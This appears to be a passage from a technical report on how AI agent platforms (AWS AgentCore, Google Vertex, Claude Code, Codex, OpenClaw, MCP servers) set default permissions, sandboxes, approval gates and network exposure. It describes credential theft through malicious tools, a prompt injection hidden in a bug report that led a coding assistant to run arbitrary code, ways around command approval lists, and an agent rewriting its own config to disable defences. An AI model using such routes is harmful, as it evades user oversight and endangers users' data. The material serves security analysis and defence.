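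The warning is in the documentation, but the toolkit creates the role when the developer runs a command. A developer who doesn't open the documentation at that moment may never see the warning. A prototype can also go into production with its original role still in place. Whether a warning is enough to discharge AWS's responsibility for the default is a separate question.

### One shared identity in a Google project

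On Google Cloud, the equivalent of an execution role is a service account. A service agent is a service account that Google manages so that one of its products can work with a customer's resources. By default, agents on Vertex AI Agent Engine run as a service agent called the "Per-Project, Per-Product Service Agent". As the name suggests, agents that keep the default share one identity with the others in their project, the unit in which a customer groups resources. AWS's toolkit at least created a role for each agent, whose permissions the owner could narrow without affecting the others.

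Unit 42's *Double Agents*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in March, examined what this identity could reach. The researchers used Google's Agent Development Kit to build an agent with a malicious tool. Whenever someone called the agent, the tool retrieved the service agent's credentials from an internal Google service that supplies them to programs on the machine. With these credentials, the researchers could list all the storage buckets in the customer's project and read every file in them. The storage permissions Unit 42 lists allow reading data but not changing or deleting it.

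The credentials also gave access to Google's side of the service. The researchers downloaded private images that form the core of the agent platform and found files naming a restricted Google bucket, which they tried to open but couldn't. The risk to customers would have been greater if an attacker could have altered those images, because other customers' agents depend on them. Google told Unit 42 that its controls prevent the service agent from altering them.

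Unit 42 wrote the malicious tool itself, so its test shows what could happen if a company deployed an agent from an untrustworthy source, or if an attacker could already run code inside an agent. It doesn't show that a prompt injection could extract the credentials from an ordinary agent. That would require the agent to have a tool that can contact the internal service.

Google accepts a request made with such credentials only if both identity and access management (IAM) permissions and OAuth scopes allow it. The permissions determine what an identity may do with each resource, and the scopes determine which Google services a particular credential works with. Unit 42 found that Agent Engine's default scopes included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and that customers couldn't edit them.

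Despite these scopes, a stolen credential would not give access to a company's mail by default, because the service agent had no IAM permission for Google Workspace, the office suite that includes mail and calendars. Unit 42 accepts that this was an effective barrier but objects that the scopes add no protection of their own. If an administrator later gave the identity access to Workspace data, perhaps so that an agent could read a calendar, the scopes would not limit the credential to calendars.

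### XM Cyber's two routes to a service agent

XM Cyber, another security company, had published a finding about the same service agent two months earlier. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) considered an attacker who already has an account in the project but few permissions, such as a junior employee or someone with a stolen login.

An attacker with permission to update an agent could hide code in one of its tools. The researchers hid theirs in a currency conversion tool. When somebody used the tool, the code ran and gave the researchers the service agent's credentials. They could then read the project's chat sessions, its agents' memories and the files in its storage buckets, even if the original account had no permission to see any of these. Deploying an update involves uploading code to a storage bucket, but Google's platform accepted a public bucket from any account, so the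 attacker didn't need storage permissions in the project.

Their other finding concerns Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads large computations over many machines. It also attaches a service agent automatically, though it isn't an agent product. Someone with the read-only "Vertex AI Viewer" role could use Google's web console to open a command line with full administrative rights on the main machine. From there, the person could obtain the service agent's credentials and read and write data in storage buckets and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

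The Ray service agent also had permission to create credentials for other accounts, but Shparaga and Hasson found that the stolen credential's narrow scopes blocked this. In Agent Engine, the scopes were broad but harmless because a permission was missing. Overly broad default permissions or scopes can therefore do limited damage as long as the other stays narrow.

Google told the researchers that the services were "working as intended", though it forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was necessary. This answer is somewhat reasonable for Agent Engine, because anyone who can change a program's code can generally use whatever the program can use. Permission to update an agent is therefore powerful on any platform, which makes it more important to limit what the default identity can access. The answer is much harder to accept for Ray, since administrators give people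 the "Viewer" role specifically to prevent them from changing anything.

Google was more forthcoming in its response to Unit 42, revising its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses and recommending that customers bring their own service account. The developer creates an account for the agent, grants it access to, for example, one storage bucket, and selects it in place of the default when deploying the agent. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* describes only the new documentation and this advice, although its headline suggests a repair. As with AWS's reply, the advice helps only customers who know about the problem.

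### What the newer AWS tools changed

By June 2026, AWS was recommending a different program, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects. AWS now offers a managed "harness", which supplies the agent's loop so that the developer only has to configure it. AWS says that if the developer deploys a harness without naming a role, the CLI creates a role with permissions for the features in use.

The sample role that AWS provides for developers who write their own is much narrower than the one Unit 42 examined. It limits memory access to stores whose names start with the harness's own prefix. It allows only interpreters that AWS owns, not the company's own, and it has no permission to invoke other agents. It doesn't include access to private images, and AWS's optional policy statement for them names a single repository. If the CLI's automatic role follows this sample, it closes all four routes that Unit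 42 described.

Developers who deploy their own code to AgentCore without the harness get less help. Their sample role in the June 2026 edition of AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* still allows the agent to download every image in the account. It has no statements about memory, interpreters or other agents' runtimes. In the invented account, this role would give access to all 30 image repositories and none of the other 27 resources. An attacker could still obtain the memory identifiers but couldn't use them unless the developer had added a wildcard memory permission. The late 2026 edition kept the image wildcard.

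That sample role also lets the agent request an access token on behalf of a user by supplying the user's identifier, without proof from a login service that the user is present. AWS tells customers to deny this action in production if their application has such proof available. The harness sample does not include this permission.

AWS also changed its warning. In June, it said that policies created by the CLI were for development and testing. By late 2026, the warning applied instead to the broad permissions of the person or program that deploys the agent. AWS had also given developers a ready-made policy for their own accounts in June, but by late 2026 it had replaced this with a description of what a deployment needs, and explained that no single least-privilege policy fits every project. These changes to the documentation don't affect an agent already deployed with the old toolkit, which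 keeps its role until its owner replaces it.

### Role manager brings back a broad default

By contrast, on 12 August 2026, AWS (2026) introduced role manager, a setting that makes its web console create roles automatically when a user sets up certain services. When the task is to run the customer's own code, AWS can't know which services the code will call, so role manager attaches PowerUserAccess, a policy that gives access to AWS services in general but not to the management of identities, organisations or account settings. This is broader than the starter toolkit's role because it also covers databases and file storage.

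AWS's security blog recommends role manager for getting started, but tells customers to disable it and narrow the roles before an application goes into production. AWS also offers a tool that reviews how each role has been used and suggests a smaller policy. The blog's example of a simple task is a rule in EventBridge, a service that passes events between programs, and AWS says that templates for specific tasks already include the permissions needed. But on 29 August, AWS's *Overview of role templates* listed the broad power-user template for five of its eight services, including EventBridge, so the broad role wasn't limited to customers' own code.

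Role manager is off by default in most accounts. According to AWS's *Create roles automatically with role manager*, it is on in accounts opened through what the company calls its new AWS experience, and their owners can't turn it off until they activate advanced features. People who use this simplified route are probably the least likely to inspect a role.

AgentCore wasn't among the eight services in late August, but AWS added it later. By late 2026, according to AWS, AgentCore attached a role automatically in accounts with role manager enabled, and developers had to choose "Customize" to use a different one. AWS's August list doesn't show which template AgentCore uses. An agent fits the company's description of code whose needs nobody knows in advance, which suggests the power-user template, but AWS may have written a narrower one, as it did for the harness. Developers can check the role's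 permissions in the console.

### Google's separate identity for each agent

Google has a more thorough alternative to the shared service agent, called agent identity, which gives every agent its own identity. In November 2025, before either research team published its findings, Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* explained how to grant or deny such an identity access to individual resources. A company with 12 agents could let only one of them read its invoices.

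The option didn't replace the default for developers who used service accounts. According to Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents*, as of March 2026 their agents ran as either the shared service agent or a custom account the developer supplied. Unit 42 says Google has since changed the deployment process in its development kit, so the code from the original test may no longer work. Neither Unit 42 nor SecurityWeek reports that Google reduced the service agent's permissions.

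By August 2026, Google had renamed Agent Engine to Agent Runtime, and Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* described agent identity as more secure than service accounts. One reason is that Google ties the credentials to the agent's certificate. An attacker who copies the credentials to another computer should be unable to use them, which would have hindered both Unit 42 and XM Cyber. The certificate doesn't stop an attacker who works through the compromised agent, so the damage still depends on the permissions the developer grants the agent.

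## Approval gates and sandboxes in coding agents and frameworks

Cloud permissions limit what an agent can do through a cloud platform, but they don't protect the files on a developer's laptop. A coding agent on the laptop normally runs under the developer's account and can change whatever the developer can. When the model requests a command, an approval gate determines whether the command runs, and a sandbox limits what it can access.

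Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, explains how approval gates and sandboxes differ. An approval gate acts before a command runs, when the command's effect can only be predicted from its text. The operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process and any process it starts, so the limits hold even if a command does more than its name suggests. However, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, while its permission rules also cover web requests and tools from MCP servers. If a user has connected an email tool through MCP, the sandbox won't stop the agent from sending mail with it.

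A sandbox for a coding agent usually restricts both file and network access. According to Anthropic, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can't change files outside the project folder, and their internet traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox that checks each destination. The network restriction is needed too, because a command can send private files to a stranger without changing anything on the disk.

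### One deletion under four settings

Suppose an agent is working in the project folder `~/shop`, and its user asks it to free some disk space. The model generates the command `rm -rf ~/archive`, which would delete a folder outside the project. When the gate is on, the agent needs the user's approval before running any command. When the sandbox is on, commands can change files only inside `~/shop`. The last column shows what happens if the command targets a folder inside the project instead.

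| Gate | Sandbox | Deleting `~/archive` | Deleting `~/shop/data` |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | The user sees the command, but the operating system blocks it even if the user approves | The folder is gone if the user approves |
| On | Off | The folder is gone if the user approves | The folder is gone if the user approves |
| Off | On | The operating system blocks the command without any question to the user | The folder is gone without a question |
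| Off | Off | The folder is gone without a question | The folder is gone without a question |

The gate can protect both folders, but only if the user reads and understands the request. If the user approves everything by reflex, the gate protects neither folder. The sandbox protects `~/archive` whatever the user does, but it can't protect `~/shop/data`, because the agent needs to change files in the project to do its job.

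Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, covers part of this gap. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox lets Codex write to the project but keeps the `.git` folder, which holds the version history, read-only. A developer can therefore restore any file in the history, but not a local database that was never committed.

Real products also let an approval override the sandbox. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. The user normally has to approve this, but if an existing rule allows the command, the retry can run without a prompt. A strict mode disables retries outside the sandbox. In the first row of the table, a user who approves the retry would lose `~/archive` despite the sandbox.

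How well a gate works also depends on what it shows the user. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Actions and Manus, an agent that works in a cloud virtual machine, give almost no context when they ask for approval. Claude Code shows the raw command, which programmers can usually judge but other people often can't. Devin, another coding agent, shows proposed code changes line by line. The survey found that most products ask for approval of single commands, the type of request that gives the user the least context.

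Sandboxes can reduce the number of approval prompts. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that letting Claude Code run sandboxed commands without asking cut its prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts are for commands that need to leave the sandbox, where a person's judgement is more useful.

### Claude Code's default gate is now a model

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read files without asking but needs a person's approval for most edits, shell commands and network requests. Manual mode was the built-in default for everyone until version 2.1.228 (2.1.233 on Windows), which made auto mode the default on some plans. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a research preview that users had to enable. From version 2.1.283, auto mode is the starting mode for interactive terminal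 and VS Code sessions on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)*, a software vendor's guide, dates this change to 28 September 2026 and attributes it to version 2.1.284.

In auto mode, reading files and editing most files in the project require no review. Most other actions go to the classifier, which blocks those that exceed the user's request or appear to come from hostile text the agent has read. By default, it also blocks a long list of actions, including deploying to production, mass-deleting cloud storage, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It should therefore block deleting `~/archive`, since the user asked to free disk space and never named that folder. The user has to name the action and its target to clear such a block.

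Wang and colleagues argue against using language models as judges because an attacker who can fool one model may be able to fool another. Anthropic addresses this risk by removing tool results from the requests that Claude Code sends to the classifier, so text on a hostile web page can't reach the classifier directly. This is a sensible precaution, but the page can still influence the agent, and the classifier reads the commands that the agent writes. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

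The classifier can also stop enforcing a user's instruction partway through a conversation. If a user tells the agent not to push code yet, the classifier treats this as a reason to block a push, but it rereads the instruction from the conversation each time. Claude Code shortens long conversations, which may remove the instruction. For anything that must not happen, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the program itself enforces.

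Claude Code has a separate check for commands that delete critical paths, including the root of the disk, the user's home folder and the working folder. If it recognises such a command in auto mode, it asks the user in the terminal and refuses if nobody answers within two minutes. `~/archive` is not one of the critical paths. The check also applies only to the `rm` and `rmdir` commands, so another command could delete a critical folder without triggering it. From version 2.1.311, users who have already turned off ordinary prompts can turn off this one too, through a setting whose name includes "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY".

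Anthropic doesn't let a settings file inside a downloaded project start a terminal session in the most permissive modes, which are auto mode and `bypassPermissions`, the mode that skips nearly all checks. The file can still select `acceptEdits`, which lets the agent edit and delete files in the project without asking. This matters for launch templates because they often include settings files that users never open.

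As of September 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it. For a new user, a model therefore reviews commands, but there is no operating-system limit on those the model wrongly allows. The sandbox can be enabled with one command on macOS, but Linux may need extra packages, and native Windows isn't supported. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. In June 2026, the sandbox still let commands read most of the computer, including files with cloud passwords and SSH keys, unless the user excluded them.

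### Codex starts with the sandbox

OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice. In version-controlled folders, Codex recommends a preset called Auto, which lets it edit files and run commands in the workspace without asking. The operating system lets these commands change files only in the workspace and temporary folders, and blocks their network access. Codex must ask before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the internet. In folders without version control, it recommends read-only access, presumably because mistakes there would be harder to undo. OpenAI's documentation listed these settings as of 7 June 2026.

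Although commands have no network access, Codex can still search the web by default. It receives results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which reduces the chance that it reads an attacker's newly written page. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

Codex also has an optional model reviewer, but its role is narrower than that of Claude Code's classifier. OpenAI describes it as a replacement for the person who would answer a request to leave the sandbox. It doesn't widen the sandbox or turn on the network for other commands. If either company's model wrongly approves a harmful command, that command may run with the developer's full access. Codex relies on its reviewer only when a command needs to leave the sandbox, while Claude Code with the sandbox off relies on its classifier for most shell commands.

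Codex has the safer default for a first launch, because the sandbox keeps an ordinary command inside the project even if every model involved misjudges it. It may be less suited to work that constantly needs the internet, such as installing packages or testing an online service. That work triggers many approval requests, and a user tired of answering them may remove the sandbox altogether.

### The defaults of six coding tools

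The table also includes Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and three agents that run in a terminal: Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and the open-source Aider. The rows for Claude Code and Codex are based on their makers' documentation. The other four are based on Wang and colleagues' survey, which describes the products as of April 2026 and omits some launch settings.

| Tool | Version or date | Runs without asking a person | Sandbox at launch | Network access for commands | What removes the gates |
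|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.283 and later (November 2026) | Reads and most edits in the project; most other actions if the classifier approves | Off (September 2026) | On, with classifier review | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` |
| Codex | June 2026 | Reads, edits and commands in a version-controlled project | On | Off | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` |
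| Cursor | April 2026 | File edits, but not shell commands | Available; launch setting not given | Not given | Auto-Run mode |
| Gemini CLI | April 2026 | Nothing in the default restricted mode | Available; launch setting not given | Not given | Not given |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | April 2026 | Nothing in a folder until the user trusts it | Not given | Not given | YOLO mode |
| Aider | April 2026 | Unclear | None | The computer's own connection | Not given |

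The settings in the last column vary in which controls they remove. In Codex, `--yolo` turns off both the approval gate and the sandbox, while `--ask-for-approval never` turns off only the approval prompts. Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` also turns off only the gate, but a new user has no sandbox in place. Anthropic says to use it only in an isolated environment, such as a container without internet access.

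Wang and colleagues classify Aider as open because it has no sandbox. But a tool without a sandbox may still ask for approval before it runs a command, so it is unclear from this classification whether Aider does.

A user can test a missing entry with a harmless request, such as asking the agent to use a shell command to create an empty file outside the project. If the agent creates the file without asking for approval, neither the approval gate nor the sandbox covers that action. If the file appears only after the user approves, the gate works, and either the sandbox is off or the approval overrode it. If the command fails with a permission error, a sandbox probably blocked it. Asking the agent to download a public web page with a shell command tests whether commands have network access.

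### What the April survey got wrong or no longer describes

In their survey, Wang and colleagues classify Claude Code and Cursor as partial, Codex, Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI as closed, and Aider as open. Claude Code's label reflects Manual mode. Auto mode also restricts dangerous actions, but a model applies most of the restrictions. They rank a model that checks another model's work as more reliable than a model told to police itself, but still a "soft target" compared with checks in ordinary code.

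Auto mode also weakens one of the paper's main findings. In April, Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 products they studied automatically compared an agent's actions with the user's request, and they concluded that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Claude Code's classifier now makes this comparison by default, and most shell commands can run with only its approval if the user hasn't added rules or enabled the sandbox. Industry practice therefore no longer unanimously supports the paper's argument that people should stay involved, though this doesn't refute the argument.

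Of the paper's three examples of open defaults, only Aider fits the paper's own definition. Cursor's Auto-Run mode and Copilot CLI's YOLO mode were never defaults, because a user has to select them. This difference matters when deciding whether the vendor or the user is responsible for an accident, since the vendor chooses only the defaults.

The survey also describes Codex's sandbox mode as fixed once a session starts, but by June users could switch to read-only mid-session with the `/permissions` command. This is useful, since Wang and colleagues found that most products make it easy to widen an agent's access during a session but offer no equally simple way to narrow it.

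### Frameworks leave both controls to the developer

A coding tool comes with an approval gate, which the user may later remove. A framework's basic loop instead runs each tool call as soon as the model issues it. To add a gate, a developer has to make the agent save its state, display the call and wait for a person's answer. Wang and colleagues describe what several frameworks offer for this.

| Framework (April 2026) | Does a tool call pause for approval? | Where does generated code run? |
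|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Only if the developer adds an interrupt or the human-approval component | Depends on the tool the developer connects |
| CrewAI | The survey lists no approval step | Depends on the tool the developer connects |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | At checkpoints or when confidence is low, if the developer configures this | Not given |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Not in the survey | Not in the survey |
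| Google Agent Development Kit | The survey lists no approval step | In a gVisor sandbox if the project uses that runtime |

LangChain's approval component lets a person approve a request, reject it or edit it first. Editing is useful when an agent proposes the right action on the wrong target, as in the disk-space example. CrewAI can restrict which tools an agent has for each task and can ask another model to check the result, but neither requires a person's approval. Google's kit relies more on isolation, using the gVisor container sandbox and logins that limit which services the agent can use. OpenAI also offers an add-on, OpenAI Guardrails, with checks that developers write in Python, but the survey doesn't treat it as an approval system.

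Wang and colleagues' survey covers features but not the official example projects, so it doesn't show where the examples execute code. Developers who start from an example have to find the function that runs generated code and check whether it sends the code to a separate container. If the function only starts a process, the code runs in the same environment as the agent and can usually read the same files and passwords.

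### Two penetration tests of commercial agents

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when both controls are weak. The IBM Research team reports two authorised attempts in 2025 to break into unnamed commercial agent products.

One was an assistant that helped developers fix bugs on GitHub. When a developer added a special tag to a bug report, the assistant copied the code, looked for the cause and could propose a fix. It could read files and use a terminal that accepted only approved commands. The assistant's makers had compiled the approved list from commands common in benchmark tests and had excluded some obviously dangerous ones.

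An attacker needed only permission to write a bug report. The researchers hid instructions in a report's underlying text, which the assistant received but a person reading the page wouldn't see. When the project's owner tagged the report, the assistant followed the instructions. Some approved commands had little-known features that start other programs, and the researchers used these to run any code they liked on the server.

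The development team treated the tag as consent to everything the assistant did afterwards. This put the approval gate in the wrong place, because the owner agreed to have a bug report analyzed and never saw the commands. Even a careful owner couldn't have noticed the instructions, because the page didn't display them.

The list of approved commands failed because it judged commands by their text. Claude Code's gate has more elaborate checks but has had related problems. Morph lists a fix from 2 October 2026 for dangerous deletions that ran without a prompt when they were inside another command, and one from 6 November for commands that could be partly hidden from the permission check. Developers will probably keep finding such gaps because a shell offers so many ways to express the same action. A sandbox avoids this particular problem because it restricts the deletion itself, however the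 model writes the command.

The GitHub assistant didn't have an adequate sandbox. The researchers could control its container through a connection to a server outside the company. From the container they could also reach internal resources, including cloud storage with copies of other projects that used the assistant. An attacker who filed a bug report in one project could therefore have read another customer's private code.

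The other product was a platform where users could build and publish their own agents. Its tools included a Python interpreter, and users could add more by writing code. Running code was an intended feature, so the researchers examined whether that code could get beyond the agent's own environment. When they asked for a program that would open a connection to the outside, the model flagged the code as possibly unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging screen also let users run their own tools without involving the model.

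The platform's container had no limits on outgoing connections, few restrictions on requests to the operating system, and access to sensitive resources on the host. It also contained security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files remained in storage after a session ended, so one user might have been able to read another's files. The developers had built the platform for experimentation and expected users to add protection before going into production. AWS gave a similar reason for the broad roles in its AgentCore toolkit, but this platform's weak settings also put the provider's own systems at risk.

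The logs would have been of limited help. Both products ran on company infrastructure that recorded activity and looked for anomalies, but the agents' commands came from a trusted internal service, so the monitoring didn't flag them. Eykholt and colleagues add that the systems didn't always record what the model intended, which tool it requested and what came back. Investigators might therefore see that a program had opened a connection but be unable to trace the connection to a sentence in a bug report. Codex can export records of approvals and tool results, but as of June 2026 this is off by default.

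Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are. Access to the GitHub assistant's source code made the researchers' work faster, but they say an outsider could have worked out similar details by experimenting. This is plausible because the assistant posted detailed replies even when an attack failed. The researchers tested that assistant in a separate copy of the live environment, so no customer lost data.

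Eykholt and colleagues also examined OpenClaw's code from February 2026 to see whether agents had become safer. They found more defences than in the 2025 products, including containers for many tools and lists of approved senders. But OpenClaw's main session ran outside the sandbox by default, with the rights of the user who started it. The Lightsail blueprint, released a month later, started with its sandbox on. A template's author can therefore make a product's defaults stricter or looser, so a user who knows only the product's name can't tell which defaults a copy has.

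An unsandboxed agent may also be able to change the files that set its restrictions. Eykholt and colleagues warn that an injected instruction could lead OpenClaw to rewrite its configuration and disable its defences, though they present this as a theoretical risk. Codex makes its `.codex` settings folder read-only within the workspace, and Claude Code applies extra checks before the agent can change most files in its `.claude` folder. In Claude Code, `--dangerously-skip-permissions` removes those checks too, so a single command in that mode can loosen the settings for later sessions.

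## Agents reachable without a password and free to contact any address

An agent's network settings determine who can send it instructions and which outside addresses it can contact while carrying them out. Approval gates and sandboxes limit what it does with those instructions.

### Instructions coming in, data going out

A program that listens for connections on the network address 127.0.0.1, known as loopback, accepts them only from programs on the same computer. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, it accepts them from every network the computer belongs to, including the internet if no firewall or router blocks them. Authentication requires each visitor to supply a password or token.

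An agent can also start in response to a trigger, with nobody at the dashboard. A common trigger is a webhook, a web address that starts the agent whenever it receives a request. A shop's payment service might call one after each sale so that an agent can send the receipt. If the payment service signs its requests, the runtime can reject any request without a valid signature. Without this check, anyone who learns the address may be able to start the agent.

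Suppose a support agent can read customer files, run commands and contact any outside address, and its gateway listens on 0.0.0.0 without a password. A stranger who finds the gateway can tell the agent to upload the files to another server, because the runtime treats the stranger as the user. This attack needs neither prompt injection nor a software flaw. A password would force the stranger to find an indirect route, such as a hostile web page the agent might read. Egress control alone would block the upload, but the stranger could still tell the agent to delete the files.

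### OpenClaw's default address, version by version

Reports disagree about whether OpenClaw's gateway was open to the internet by default, but on an ordinary computer it wasn't. An entry in GitLab's database of software flaws, covering versions up to 2026.2.9, notes that the gateway binds to loopback by default. OpenClaw's documentation gives the same default for versions 2026.2.15 and 2026.2.20.

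Containers later became an exception. Loopback inside a container means the container itself, so a browser on the host can't connect to a gateway that listens there. By 28 April 2026, OpenClaw's default in containers was "auto", which makes the gateway listen on 0.0.0.0, according to OpenClaw's *Network exposure* as of 25 October. In May, OpenClaw (2026) extended the exception to Fly Machines, a type of rented virtual machine.

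The exception doesn't put an agent on the internet by itself. OpenClaw's standard image doesn't forward any port from the host to the container, so someone has to set that up. The gateway also won't start on a non-loopback address without authentication. But other containers on the same network can reach it without forwarding.

In September, OpenClaw's *Configuration* said that a gateway in Docker listened on loopback by default, and suggested opening it to all interfaces as one way to make it reachable. This was probably out of date, because the April documentation, the May release notes and the October documentation all include an exception to that default for containers.

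OpenClaw's authentication settings changed more than its address setting did. The *Changelog* (2026) shows that shortly after version 2026.1.9, the set-up process began creating a token by default, even for local gateways. Users could still choose to run without authentication until version 2026.1.29 removed that option. By September the option was available again, but only as a manual setting that the documentation reserves for trusted local use.

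| Version or date | Listening address if the user sets nothing | Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, before 2026.1.29 | Loopback | Token created at set-up soon after 2026.1.9; the user could turn authentication off |
| 2026.1.29 to 2026.2.20 | Loopback | Required |
| 28 April 2026 | Loopback; chosen automatically in a container | Required |
| 2026.5.10-beta.5 | The same, with Fly Machines counted as containers | Required |
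| 25 October 2026 | Loopback; 0.0.0.0 in a detected container | Required unless the user manually disables it for local use |

Under OpenClaw's riskiest early default, an agent connected to Telegram or a similar app could accept instructions from anyone if its owner hadn't set up a list of allowed senders. Since version 2026.1.8, the owner has had to approve each new sender by default, a change that OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026) calls urgent. An internet scan for open gateways wouldn't find an agent exposed in this way, because strangers reach it through the messaging app.

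### How outsiders can reach a local gateway

A reverse proxy is a web server that accepts visitors from the internet and forwards their requests to another program. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, its connections come from loopback, so a gateway that trusts local connections may treat a stranger as the owner. The Lightsail blueprint also places a web server in front of its gateway, but visitors need a token and an approved device.

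OpenClaw tightened its handling of proxies in version 2026.1.24-3. A similar flaw affected its webhook for BlueBubbles, which connects the agent to Apple's iMessage. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) explains that the webhook treated any request from the same machine as authenticated, so an outsider could bypass its password by going through a local proxy. By September, OpenClaw rejected requests from a local proxy to routes protected by a password or token unless the user had listed that proxy as trusted.

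MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, reports that in late January a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages on the public internet. The researcher read credentials for connected applications from the configuration file, and gained full administrative rights inside the agent's container by giving the agent instructions through its chat page. MITRE's summary doesn't explain how the pages became public, but misconfigured proxies are a plausible cause.

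An attacker can send a request to a gateway through its owner's browser even if the gateway can't be reached directly from the internet. According to MITRE, the crafted-link flaw that OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.1.29 let a malicious page make the victim's browser connect to the local gateway.

Publishing a container's port can also bypass the host's firewall, because Docker sends the traffic through its own forwarding rules and a firewall rule that blocks incoming connections to the host may not apply. A user who has closed the port in the firewall could still have a publicly reachable agent. OpenClaw's documentation explains how to add a rule that does apply to this traffic.

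Third-party templates can replace OpenClaw's defaults. An undated quick-start guide by E2B, which provides cloud sandboxes, starts the gateway with `--bind lan`, which makes it listen on all network interfaces (0.0.0.0). The guide's code also turns off the check that a browser belongs to an approved device. If the developer doesn't supply an access token, the code uses `my-gateway-token`, which anyone can read in the guide. An OpenClaw token gives full control of the gateway.

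OpenClaw has since removed part of this risk. By September, the option to turn off the device check no longer had any effect, and the gateway would not start with published example tokens. The documentation doesn't specify whether E2B's token is one of them.

### Why the counts of exposed agents differ

According to *OpenClaw in the Wild* by Censys, which sells data from internet scans, 21,639 OpenClaw instances were visible on the internet on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. A scanner tries to connect to a huge number of internet addresses and records the replies, which a researcher then searches for something that identifies the product.

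Censys searched for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", after OpenClaw's earlier names, so its count would miss any page with a newer title. Most of the instances it counted still required a token, so a stranger could open their login pages but couldn't control the agents without one.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard, which sells security ratings, found a higher count of 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 per address. The headline *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gives SecurityScorecard's later, higher total.

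Other totals vary even more. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted more than 30,000 instances between 27 January and 8 February for Bitsight, another seller of security ratings. Claw Times repeats an interview in which Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran a live Censys search and found almost 500,000, up from 230,000 a week earlier. The highest figure, 605,904, comes from fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, a page that also promotes a product for hosting agents securely.

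Some of the increase was probably real, since OpenClaw was spreading quickly, but the counting method also makes a large difference. If one server answers on two ports and has a domain name, a scan that counts addresses finds one instance, a scan that counts services finds two, and a scan that adds named websites may find three. If the server moves to a new address during a two-week scan, any of these methods may count it again. A loose search can also match pages that merely resemble OpenClaw's.

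Scans also miss some agents. Censys notes that many owners reportedly use Cloudflare Tunnels, which provide remote access without exposing the server directly, and that nobody has published a reliable count of these setups. The totals are therefore rough measures of how many gateways were visible, and combining different companies' figures would not show a reliable trend.

SecurityScorecard also reported that 63% of the deployments it observed were vulnerable, and that attackers could run commands on 12,812 instances, about 32% of its total, which is more serious than a visible login page. Some instances run outdated software and some listen on a public address, but fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. The company also linked 549 instances to earlier breach activity, but this doesn't establish that the attackers got in through OpenClaw.

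None of these scans distinguishes exposure shipped by a vendor from exposure created by a user. Because OpenClaw's gateway used a loopback address by default, a public gateway on an ordinary computer in January or February usually meant that someone had changed the address or put a proxy in front of it. That person may have been the user or the author of a template like E2B's. The early counts are therefore weak evidence that OpenClaw's own network default was unsafe, though they do show how often people changed it.

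### Microsoft's cases of missing authentication

In May 2026, Microsoft reported on what it calls exploitable misconfigurations, in which a service is open to the internet and has weak or no authentication. In anonymised signals from Defender for Cloud, a security product Microsoft sells, misconfigurations account for more than half of successful attacks on cloud-native workloads, which include AI applications and other software.

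Microsoft found that 15% of remote MCP servers were severely insecure and gave unauthenticated access to sensitive data and operations. Some of the exposed servers connected to ticketing systems, human resources systems and private code repositories. MCP supports authentication but doesn't require it, so each server's developer has to add it. The faulty servers also carried out requests with their own permissions instead of the requester's. A stranger could therefore use whatever the server could use, without first taking over an agent.

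The 15% figure covers only the remote MCP servers in Microsoft's data. Many MCP servers run locally on a user's computer, where outsiders usually can't connect to them. Microsoft doesn't give the number of servers in its sample, and companies that use Defender for Cloud may be larger or more careful than others.

Microsoft's example of Mage AI, an open-source platform for building data and AI pipelines, contradicts the company's description of misconfigurations as the result of users' choices. Mage AI's official Helm chart, a package of settings for installing it on the container platform Kubernetes, put the application on the internet without authentication by default. Visitors to the web page could run shell commands through an account with almost complete control of the cluster, the group of machines that Kubernetes manages. Attackers exploited this before Mage AI turned authentication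 on by default. Microsoft doesn't say whether Mage AI also reduced the account's permissions or stopped making the page public.

Two other products lacked authentication but weren't public by default. The open-source framework kagent runs agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. If a company makes its installation public, a stranger can ask an agent to start a program with high privileges or retrieve the keys for the company's AI services. AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's tool for building groups of agents, can expose such keys in plain text.

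The table shows what separates each product's defaults from control by a stranger.

| Product and date | Public by default? | Authentication by default? | What else has to happen |
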